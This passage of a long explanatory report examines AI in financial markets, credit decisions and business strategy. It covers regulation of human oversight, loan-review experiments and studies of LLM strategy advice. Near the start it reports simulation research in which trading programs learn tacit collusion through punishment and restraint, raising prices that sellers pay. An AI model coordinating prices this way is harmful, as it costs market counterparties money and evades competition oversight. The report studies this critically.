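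Dou and colleagues found two ways in which programs reach the profitable outcome without exchanging messages, one of which is punishment. If A buys 4,000 shares while B buys 3,000, the price rises to €107, and B can respond by buying 4,000 in the following rounds. A gains €2,000 once, then loses €2,000 in every round of the punishment. Both programs can learn by trial and error that restraint is more profitable.

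Punishment works only if the price shows when a program has stopped cooperating. When many other people are trading at random, a price of €107 may not show that. The second route works in those conditions. If random trades move the price by €3 either way, profit changes by €12,000 on 4,000 shares but by only €9,000 on 3,000. Large purchases therefore produce the worst single results, and a program that gets one may abandon them for good. A lucky result has no lasting effect, because the program keeps using the strategy and the luck averages out. Because neither program has learned properly, both drift towards 3,000 shares.

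Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and that the researchers say there was none. He has a point about the word, but sellers in the example still lose €2 a share. The lack of an agreement also makes the problem harder for competition authorities, who traditionally look for one.

It is less clear that real trading programs would behave this way. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative proof of concept, and every trader in it used the same simple algorithm with the same settings. A competitor with a better algorithm could break up the second kind of restraint. They argue that no firm would want to upgrade first, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink, but they seem to overestimate how patient trading firms are.

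### What real markets have shown

The herding, withdrawal and collusion results all come from simulations, and there is much less evidence from real markets. Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, most leading models lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions when given the same instructions. This counts against the idea that they all behave alike, though the contests are small and provide little evidence of how models would behave in a panic.

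AFM's main market example is from April 2025, when an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up. It gained trillions of dollars in market value and lost them again before the White House denied the story. AFM attributes the swing partly to trading models that processed the post. But people read it too, and older headline-scanning programs could have reacted without any AI agent choosing a strategy. The Emulex hoax caused a similar rush in 2000, long before LLMs existed.

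### How regulators have responded

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". This was already true of ordinary algorithms in fast trading. With agents, a person also no longer chooses the strategy, unless the firm deliberately keeps that step. Keeping it is consistent with Breeden's remark, because a firm could let an agent place orders freely and still require approval before it adopts a new strategy. But it would be hard to decide what counts as new when the agent adjusts its behaviour all day. FMSB recognises a related problem, that highly autonomous agents would be hard to test under the present rules.

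Breeden wants authorities to ask whether agents' actions can be observed and contained across the whole system as well as within each firm. The Bank of England is exploring guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. It is also considering whether developers could build public policy objectives into the goals they give agents.

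The Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are working on a simulation to learn which features of an agent lead to herding. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the simulation will compare LLMs acting as portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and its project page gave no results in late August.

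The Dutch regulator, the AFM, puts more emphasis on people. In *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), which announced its April report, it called for "visible human oversight and clear responsibilities", though this does not require a person to approve each order. The report proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel orders should have a sponsor of record, a person or company that answers for it, and that any agents it creates should inherit its regulatory status.

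AFM also wants firms to test whether their models would react the same way as other firms' models under stress. FMSB considers such risks uncertain and still in the future, and for now trusts independent controls around each system to contain them. Those controls can protect a firm from its own agent, but a firm testing its agent against a crash has to guess how its competitors' agents will behave. A supervisor could run the same false headline through many firms' agents at once and add up the orders.

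## When must a person review an automated credit decision?

The EU, Britain and the United States do not require lenders to have a person check every credit application. In the EU, software may refuse a loan without human review, but generally only if the applicant can then ask a person to reconsider. British law is similar but somewhat more permissive. American law entitles the applicant to the reasons for a refusal, but generally not to a human reviewer.

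Credit decisions fall between trading and strategy because a lender can test its software on thousands of past loans, but only on those it granted, and each mistake affects one person. When a pre-trade control wrongly blocks an order, the trader corrects it within minutes and the firm bears the cost, but an applicant wrongly refused a car loan may have to turn down a job she can't reach by bus.

### The borrowers a lender never sees

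Suppose 10,000 people apply for car loans of €8,000. The lender earns €1,000 when a borrower repays and loses €5,000 when one defaults, so it breaks even if one borrower in six defaults. Its software accepts 8,000 applicants and correctly predicts that 5% of them will default. It refuses the other 2,000 because it estimates their average default risk at 20%. That estimate may be right, or their true risk may be only 10%.

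| Invented figures | True risk of refused applicants is 20% | True risk of refused applicants is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants who default | 400 of 8,000 | 400 of 8,000 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 400 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 1,600 of 2,000 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| Average result of lending to a refused applicant | €200 loss | €400 profit |

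The lender's records contain only the first row, which is the same in both columns. If the true risk is 10%, the lender gives up €800,000 in profit while its reports show the model predicting perfectly. Retraining the software on recent loans won't correct the error, because all those loans went to people the software had accepted. Anand and colleagues' learning programs got stuck in much the same way when they stopped choosing an option and so collected no evidence that it was profitable.

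Even if the software is right, 1,600 of the 2,000 refused applicants would have repaid. The software cannot identify them, and lending to the whole group loses money. An applicant who protests that she would have repaid is therefore probably telling the truth, but a reviewer who believed everyone who said so would cost the lender €400,000. To do better than the software, the reviewer needs information that separates the 1,600 from the 400 who would not have repaid.

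The lender could measure the risk by lending to 200 of the refused applicants at random. About 40 would default if the software is right and about 20 if the true risk is 10%, a much larger gap than chance would usually produce. If the software is right, the test costs about €40,000 and leaves some 40 people with debts they can't repay, which is a good reason to keep such tests small. Loans that employees approve against the software's advice also provide evidence, but employees pick the most promising applicants, so those loans are a poor guide to the rest.

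### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to decisions about a person that are based only on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads the article's "right" not to be subject to such decisions as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects. A lender may still decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A national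 law that authorises automated decisions must also provide suitable safeguards.

A lender can therefore comply in two ways. An employee can review the application before a refusal goes out, which takes the case outside Article 22 if the employee really makes the decision. Or the lender can use software to refuse the application under one of the article's exceptions, and have an employee review the refusal for anyone who asks.

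The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states are due to apply from 20 November 2026, extends the right to human intervention to creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if only in part. A lender will therefore not avoid it by having an employee sign off the result.

### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency, and it was unclear whether the lender or the agency then makes the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that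 its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU disagreed, holding that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in deciding whether to grant credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

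According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave, in which an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score plainly decides the matter, whatever the bank calls it. If the bank looks at other evidence and lends to 40 of those 100, the agency has a much better argument that it supplies only decision support. The judgment sets no percentage, so the cases in between are uncertain.

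As with ESMA's trader who clicks to confirm an order, the last human action makes little difference to whether the rules apply. A trading firm covered by the rules on algorithmic trading must install controls, but a credit agency covered by Article 22 may not produce the score at all unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided an exception.

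### Explaining a refusal

An applicant can hardly contest a decision that she doesn't understand. The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU had to decide what that means after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. The company relied on an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which the customer failed despite a good credit score.

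In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Sending her the formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The agency may, for example, tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*, a summary of the ruling, adds that if the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the authority or court can examine them in private.

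For the car loan, a useful explanation might read: "We estimated your risk of default at 19%. The main reasons were a monthly income of €1,190 and two missed payments last year. Without the missed payments, the estimate would have been 11%." If the applicant earns €1,910, she can see that two digits of her income were transposed. She could not have found the error from a general statement that the lender considers income and payment history.

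### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system as well as the individual decision. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but not, as CMS notes, AI used in trading, even though a faulty trading program can lose more in an hour than a lender does in a year. The difference makes sense if the purpose is to protect individuals, since a trading firm mostly loses its own money and already has financial supervisors. The credit category covers only natural persons, so it excludes software that decides how much credit a company gets.

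Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware of automation bias. The lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan, so it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene. It also requires fairly little to counter automation bias, since a loan officer who has taken a course on the bias may still lack the time to examine a file.

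These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but were postponed by an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, an applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

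### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally take significant decisions by software alone without relying on one of the EU's exceptions. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health data. The organisation must tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. Her rights after a refusal are therefore close to those in the EU.

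The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". This writes into law the EDPS's distinction between deciding and merely agreeing. The Act does not specify how much involvement counts as meaningful, but a lender whose employees confirm every refusal in seconds would have trouble showing that their involvement qualifies.

The American approach is older and relies on lenders explaining their refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason under Regulation B. An applicant whose income the lender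 misread can use the reasons to spot the mistake and apply again, but the lender need not have a person hear her objection.

### Do loan officers improve on the software?

The law gives the applicant access to a person but doesn't guarantee that the person will decide better. Two large field experiments offer evidence on whether people do decide better, and their results seem at first to conflict.

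Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied one of the ten largest American car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. Underwriting means assessing a loan and setting its terms. The lender randomly assigned half of about 2 million applications to its human underwriters and half to the machine. About 140,000 of the applications became loans. The machine was fairly simple. According to the paper's appendix, it was an equation produced by a regression on past defaults. The human underwriters used written guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

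The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1% of the money invested, against 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a relative improvement of 10.2%. The default rate on the machine's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, or 6.8% in relative terms. The machine also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, on an average rate of about 19%. That adds roughly €35 to the first year's interest on an €8,000 loan, so some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more.

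Much of the underwriters' trouble involved one rule for high-risk borrowers. A loan above 125% of the car's value ($12,500 for a $10,000 car) required an exception and a higher interest rate, which made the lender's offer less competitive. The underwriters made an unusual number of loans just below that limit, to riskier borrowers and at lower rates. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'.

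In *Rise of the Machines*, a discussion of the study for a finance conference, Indarte (2021) gives a likely motive. The underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Some of them probably used their discretion to win contracts. An employer could reduce that problem by changing how it pays underwriters, without buying any software.

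The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and the machine performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones. This raises doubts about automating the clear cases and sending the difficult ones to underwriters. Indarte doubts that the result shows a lack of ability, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If so, underwriters with different incentives might handle them well.

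The experiment has other limits. Jansen and colleagues had to estimate part of the profit on loans that were still running when their data ended, though the gap was about the same for loans that had finished. Indarte would have liked to see the characteristics of refused applicants, to check that the two groups were alike. The experiment also can't show whether people or the machine turned away more good borrowers, because it has no outcomes for refused applicants. And it compared people with a machine that made the decisions in their place, without human review.

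Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested a setup closer to human review. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, with an average of over 7,000 such customers each. A credit platform gave the suppliers a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. From 30 November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, could also use a slider to raise or lower the limit if they had information that was not in the model.

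The suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They moved credit from some customers to others. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that customers paid late fell by 13% more than in the control group. The benefit came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

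Discretion worked less well when suppliers were competing for a customer. In those cases, suppliers with the slider had more trouble with late payment than the control group, although their total orders grew much faster. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, or sales staff may have talked them into it. *Machine plus man* (2020), the published version, reports in its abstract only that the slider's effects were stronger in competitive markets, so this part of the result is hard to interpret.

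Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello and colleagues had not registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could have chosen the customer groups after seeing the data, though they argue that earlier theory guided the choice. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. Above all, the borrowers were companies that bought regularly from the lender. A supplier may hear that a customer has just won a large order, but an employee reviewing a stranger's online application usually has no information that the software lacks.

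That helps reconcile the two experiments. The suppliers could add information of their own, while the car lender's underwriters worked mostly from the application and had a reason to approve loans. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, report a similar pattern at an online lender to small businesses, where loan officers could see an AI recommendation when making decisions. The officers added more profit when decisions used soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into a database) and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

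Another field experiment suggests reviewers can also help by spotting contradictions in the software's reasoning. In the Arizona State University interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes showing some loan evaluators the main factors behind each recommendation. These evaluators did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse. The interview gives no figures, so the size of the gain is unclear, and the experiment does not show whether reviewers catch errors outside lending.

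### Accuracy and the right to be heard

These experiments all measure whether people make lending more accurate or more profitable. The law also gives applicants a right to be heard, whether or not a person would decide better than the software. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU's list of safeguards includes human intervention and the chance to express a point of view and challenge the decision, in addition to sound statistical methods and the correction of errors. If accuracy and profit were the only reasons for review, the car lender could reasonably abolish it for most loans.

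A hearing is much easier to justify when an applicant disputes a fact, such as when she says that the lender has confused her with her sister or that she repaid the debt on her file two years ago. A model can be accurate across 10,000 applicants and still use a false fact about one of them, and that applicant is often the only person who knows it is false. The case for a hearing is weakest when she merely asks for a more generous view of her prospects. Hearings cost money and may favour applicants who argue well over equally reliable ones who don't, so one can object that they are pointless if they don't improve decisions on average.

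To improve accuracy, the lender should choose which files to review, concentrating on those where employees may have information the software lacks, and should compare the results with similar files that nobody reviewed. To hear applicants, the lender has to let them request a review and grant it even when the software's prediction is nearly certain. The reviewer then needs time and the authority to change the result. In many cases it would be enough to correct the facts and run the software again, which makes an applicant's charm less likely to affect the decision.

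Hearing applicants also takes less staff time than one might expect. If an employee spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 applications in the example, the work would take almost 1,700 hours. If one refused applicant in twenty asked for a review and each review took an hour, the reviews would take 100 hours. But this arrangement helps only those who ask, and the applicant with the transposed digits will ask only if the refusal letter shows her the income figure that the software used.

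## How good is AI advice on strategy?

LLMs can predict which new products will attract the most money, and the best of them have beaten managers and investors at it. Their advice on a company's direction is less impressive. When researchers ask them to choose between broad strategies, they tend to recommend the same ones to very different companies. In a business simulation, several of the most advanced models scored below the average MBA student.

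### Thirty ventures with unknown results

AI forecasts are hard to judge because an LLM may just be repeating the outcome from its training data, as Google's model did with the hacked Associated Press tweet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided this problem by testing forecasts for 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay towards a product before it exists. All 30 had launched after the LLMs' training data ended. The researchers collected every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and put them in a public archive before the results were known.

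GPT-5 first wrote a summary of about 500 words for each of the 30 projects, covering topics such as the product, team and risks but leaving out the project's name and how much it had raised so far. Then 19 LLMs each predicted which project in every pair would raise more. They judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because LLMs can favour whichever option comes first. Each LLM therefore made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined each project's rank.

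The human competitors worked from the same summaries. The researchers recruited 346 managers online, asked each to make three comparisons, and combined their answers into one ranking. The three investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital. They each ranked all 30 projects on paper, and worked on camera so that they could not consult an AI.

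The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted order with the actual one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect forecast scores 1, a random one scores about 0, and a fully reversed one scores −1.

Suppose five projects finish in the order A, B, C, D, E. A forecaster who predicted B, A, C, E, D was one place out on four of them, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Another forecaster predicted B, C, D, E, A. She put four projects in the right order relative to one another but placed the winner last. Her Σ*d*² is 20 and her ρ is 0, because squaring the gaps makes one large miss lower ρ more than several small ones.

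| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best LLM) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the best investor's share of correct pairs is roughly 60%, but 67% fits a rank correlation of 0.45 better.)

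Gemini's lead over the combined managers is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, with a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Picking the winner out of 19 LLMs after the event also makes Gemini look somewhat better than it is. When the researchers repeated the contest for LLMs alone with 26 other projects, Gemini scored 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 scored 0.69, both still high.

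A manager would have had trouble choosing which LLM to ask. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished near the bottom of the LLMs in the first contest, even though they do well on most general tests of ability. The smallest of Google's three Gemma models beat the largest.

The evidence on human performance is weaker than it looks. Each manager saw only six projects, so 0.19 is the score of the whole group, whose members may have applied different standards, and not that of a typical manager. Three young investors also can't represent the profession, especially when their scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

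The last column of the table gives a different result, with the crowd of managers doing about as well as the leading LLMs. It divides the total raised by a forecaster's five favourites by the total raised by the five most successful projects. An investor with money for five projects would care more about this measure than about the order of the failures. But the score can depend heavily on one project. The paper's figures imply that the top five raised about $1.17 million between them, of which one project raised $482,000. Ranking that project sixth instead of fifth would lower a forecaster's score by about 40 percentage points.

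Csaszar and his co-authors also found no gains from teaming people with LLMs. When they averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the result scored 0.67, below Gemini alone. Averaging helps when two forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, but here the investor was much weaker. The researchers warn that a person who makes the final selection can spoil a good machine ranking. However, they only merged finished rankings, so the investors and LLMs never worked together. An investor who had read Gemini's reasoning might have spotted a mistake in it.

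### One answer or many

The contest ranked each project using 58 separate comparisons, whereas a chief executive may ask an LLM once and take the reply to the board.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes a study in which Doshi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to generate 60 business models for start-ups, then had groups of LLMs compare them in pairs. They repeated the exercise with 60 real business plans from a university competition. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts.

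Doshi and colleagues combined answers from different models, roles and prompts. Asking one model the same question ten times helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes, and repeated mistakes do not average out. The same was true of the shared errors in Ross and colleagues' trading models. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, ten answers are worth only about 1.1 independent ones. Csaszar and colleagues ran four models ten times each and found no average improvement. Three models got slightly better and one got clearly worse.

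Agreement with experts is also a low standard for AI advice. In the Kickstarter contest, the investors disagreed with one another and one of them did no better than chance, so an LLM that copied him would have done no better than chance either.

### The same strategy for everyone

Asking an LLM the same question repeatedly can also hide a bias, because a model that always leans the same way looks reliable. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, describes a test in which seven LLMs were asked to choose between pairs of opposing strategies, 50 times for each pair. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-5 (through its programming interface), Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral. The choices included whether a company should stand out from its rivals or compete on cost, replace workers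 with technology or use technology to help them, centralise or decentralise, and compete or collaborate.

The LLMs overwhelmingly recommended that companies stand out, help workers and plan for the long term. They differed much only on whether to find new markets or improve the existing business. The researchers call such advice "trendslop" because it follows management fashion more than the company's situation.

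Changing the prompt did not reliably prevent this. The team ran more than 15,000 trials on GPT-5, in which they changed the framing, asked for pros and cons, or promised the model a reward. On standing out and on helping workers, none of the changes made the favoured answer as much as 2% less likely. On the other five choices, the prompts shifted the answers by 22% on average, sometimes towards the fashionable option. Most of that shift came from listing the options in the opposite order, which made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

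Another 15,000 trials varied the company. GPT-5 received anything from a one-line mention of the industry to a detailed description, for firms ranging from a technology start-up to a traditional builder. On average, this moved the answers by only 11%, again in both directions. (The article leaves it unclear whether these figures are percentages or percentage points.)

When GPT-5 did not have to choose between two strategies, it often recommended doing both. A medium-sized company that tries to do both may do neither well. For example, to be the cheapest supplier, a pump manufacturer needs long production runs of a few models, but to stand out it needs engineers who adapt pumps to each customer.

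These results do not prove that the advice was wrong. If most companies should plan for the long term, an adviser who always recommends it will usually be right, and the experiment did not record how any strategy turned out. The effect of option order is stronger evidence of a fault, since listing two strategies in a different order doesn't change their merits. The small effect of context also counts against the LLMs because, as the researchers point out, Walmart and Costco built their businesses on low costs.

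Romasanta and colleagues blame the training text, in which enthusiastic articles about innovation far outnumber accounts of efficient supply chains. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. AI companies also adjust their models after training to give answers that people like, which could have a similar effect. The article omits the full wording of the prompts and gives no margins of error, so the work would be hard to repeat exactly.

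Advice to stand out is also less useful when every competitor receives it. If every pump maker gets the same LLM advice to sell premium pumps with sensors, the premium market will become crowded and the makers of cheap pumps will have fewer rivals.

### When the adviser favours AI

AI is one fashionable subject that LLMs often recommend. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 LLMs for five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to follow or what kind of start-up to found. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. It was in nearly all the lists about study and start-ups but in only 41% of those about investment.

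No one knows how often AI should appear in such lists, so the researchers also ran a test that could be checked against real pay. They gave the LLMs real jobs from American government records and asked them to estimate the salary. Giving a job an AI-related title, while keeping the same occupation, location and industry, raised the estimate by about 10%. In the records, AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than matched jobs, so the LLMs had exaggerated a real difference. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for similar jobs outside AI.

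Trabelsi and colleagues turned extended reasoning off or down to its minimum where they could, so a model with more time to reason might do better. They also did not test company valuations. But if the bias carries over to valuations, the pump manufacturer's LLM might overrate a competitor that advertises "AI-powered maintenance", and a 10% error on a €200 million purchase would be €20 million.

### Eight years at a battery company

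Choosing between two labels is a crude test of strategy, because a manager normally sees figures, acts on them and deals with the results. Allen and McDonald had LLMs play Back Bay Battery, a business school simulation in which the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. At first, an established technology brings in about 80% of revenue and an emerging one the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two technologies.

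The established business starts to decline around the fourth year. The new technology can grow very quickly, but only after several years of investment that reduces profit. Players who ignore it can make good profits and still end with a shrinking company, while those who commit too much to it too early run out of money. The simulation dismisses players who lose money for three years in a row or whose sales fall far short of their forecasts.

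The LLMs' training data might have included guides to the game, so the researchers changed the names of the company, its technologies and its customers, and rewrote the introduction. They tested 34 models and compared the results with those from the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the students' average. More advanced models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both the students and the best earlier LLMs. They earned high profits from the old technology but neglected the new one. In one run, GPT-5 stopped research on the new technology because development would take too long and the product did not suit current customers. Both reasons were true at the time, but the decision did not take into account what the research was for.

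The ranking depends partly on how the researchers kept score. Profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology each count for a third, and each is scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. A run that scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0 averages 0.4, so it ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all three. An owner who planned to retire after eight years might well prefer the first run. The standard prompt did not tell the LLMs which result mattered, so GPT-5's advice may have served a different goal from the one the researchers scored.

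To check this, Allen and McDonald used one sentence in the prompt to tell the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5 improved slightly but still scored lower than the best earlier models had with the original prompt. Models such as o3-mini, which had been among the best players, took the new instruction too far, ruined the old business and lost their jobs early.

The students' average also needs some caution, because they had been studying this kind of problem in class and played at home, where the researchers could not supervise them. The comparison between LLMs is more reliable because they all played under the same conditions.

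These results look odd beside those of the other studies. GPT-5 strongly favoured long-term thinking when Romasanta and colleagues asked about it in general terms, but cut long-term research when it had a budget to manage. Gemini 2.5 Pro won the Kickstarter contest but scored below the students here. An LLM's stated principles may therefore be a poor guide to what it recommends once it has the accounts, and skill at picking ventures may not carry over to running a company.

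The Kickstarter and battery studies used models from 2025 or earlier, which AI companies have since replaced. Only a new test can show whether the replacements give better advice on strategy. In the battery simulation, scores fell as the models advanced, even while their results in science and other subjects kept improving.

### Can past data supply a new theory?

Felin and Holweg (2024) object on principle to using AI for strategy. In a passage that Allen and McDonald quote, they describe AI's use of knowledge as "largely backward-looking and imitative", whereas people can look forward and create something new. An LLM learns which words and ideas have gone together in the past. They argue that a valuable strategy begins with a theory of cause and effect that existing data do not support, and that a company has to act on the theory before supporting data can exist.

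Suppose an engineer at the pump manufacturer thinks food factories would rather pay for each litre pumped than buy a pump, because a breakdown costs them more than the pump does. No pump maker in her market has offered such a contract, so the company cannot use past sales to check whether she is right. It can find out only by offering the contract to a few customers.

*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) argues that both the strengths and the weaknesses of LLMs come from their sensitivity to how often something appears in the training data. This would explain why they recommend popular strategies, and it suggests that they would undervalue the engineer's idea because nobody has written about it.

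One reply is that many new strategies are old ones from another industry. Makers of aircraft engines have long charged some airlines by the hour flown, and an LLM that has read about this could suggest the same arrangement for pumps. Csaszar and colleagues cite experiments by Sen and colleagues (2026) in which LLMs were better than people at finding the analogy with the right structure. Neither the LLM nor the engineer can show in advance that the arrangement will work for pumps.

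Csaszar and colleagues also take the Kickstarter result as evidence that LLMs do more than repeat surface patterns, because the best models made good predictions about projects that did not exist when the models were trained. But a new phone case can resemble hundreds of earlier ones, so the models may still have relied on familiar patterns. The researchers accept that their evidence covers only the evaluation of other people's ideas, and it does not show that an LLM could have invented the products.

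The battery simulation does not settle the dispute. Allen and McDonald see the success of o3-mini and similar models as a hint that LLMs can reason in unfamiliar situations. But the game's lesson, that an established company should invest in a new technology before the old one declines, is a standard theory in business schools. The researchers disguised the game but deliberately let the LLMs use such general knowledge, so a model could do well by applying a theory it had read. The later models' neglect of the new technology fits Felin and Holweg's description better, although the earlier models show that LLMs need not behave that way.

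The objection is a convincing warning about where new strategies come from, but it does not show that LLMs are bad at judging a strategy once somebody has proposed it. Most managers rarely produce a new theory of their industry either, so comparing LLMs with the most inventive founders sets a standard that few human advisers would meet. A direct test would be slow and expensive because companies would have to try strategies from both LLMs and managers and compare the results.

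### Why choosing a direction is harder

Kickstarter makes forecasting unusually easy to study. The 30 options already existed, one figure measured success, and the campaigns closed within weeks. The forecasters could not affect the results. By contrast, the pump manufacturer's board has to think of its own options. Instead of buying the competitor, it could build a factory, license a design or keep the money. Its directors may disagree about whether success means profit, growth or keeping the company independent.

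The outcome also depends on what the company does next. The purchase may fail because the two sales teams refuse to cooperate, or because another rival cuts its prices while managers are busy with the merger. Csaszar and colleagues say their contest does not cover acquisitions, since the result depends partly on how well the buyer combines the two businesses.

Even the 79% figure probably overstates how well an LLM would choose between a board's final options. It covers all 435 pairs of projects, including the easy ones. Six of the 30 projects raised less than $100, and a forecaster gets as much credit for ranking one of them below the $482,000 winner as for separating two close competitors. A board has usually discarded the obvious failures before it votes. The LLMs generally scored lower on the second set of projects, where more of the results were close together.

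Somebody also has to decide which result to aim for, just as somebody has to set the lender's cut-off for loans. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that advanced LLMs often give rational answers to questions about beliefs, but that their answers to questions about preferences become more like people's as the models advance. Predicting which project will raise more money is a matter of belief, but whether the pump manufacturer should accept five years of lower profit to become the market leader depends partly on what its owners want.

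LLMs look most useful earlier in the process. If the manufacturer had a list of 60 possible targets and similar information about each, it could have an LLM compare them in pairs, presenting each pair in both orders, and give its staff the top ten to investigate. This is close to what the Kickstarter contest tested, and Csaszar and colleagues suggest the same use for teams screening possible acquisitions. However, they measured money raised within weeks, while the manufacturer wants to know which company will be worth owning in ten years.

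*The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making* (Qu, Kumar and Tong, 2026) examines AI forecasts for acquisitions. According to a short summary by the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division, predictions inform the decision beforehand and help the company learn afterwards. Suppose the pump manufacturer's LLM forecasts that the merger will save €12 million a year on steel and motors, but the actual saving is €4 million. One miss is weak evidence of the LLM's general ability. But if the company wrote down the assumptions behind the forecast, it can check whether the suppliers refused a discount or its own factories never agreed on common parts.

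## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

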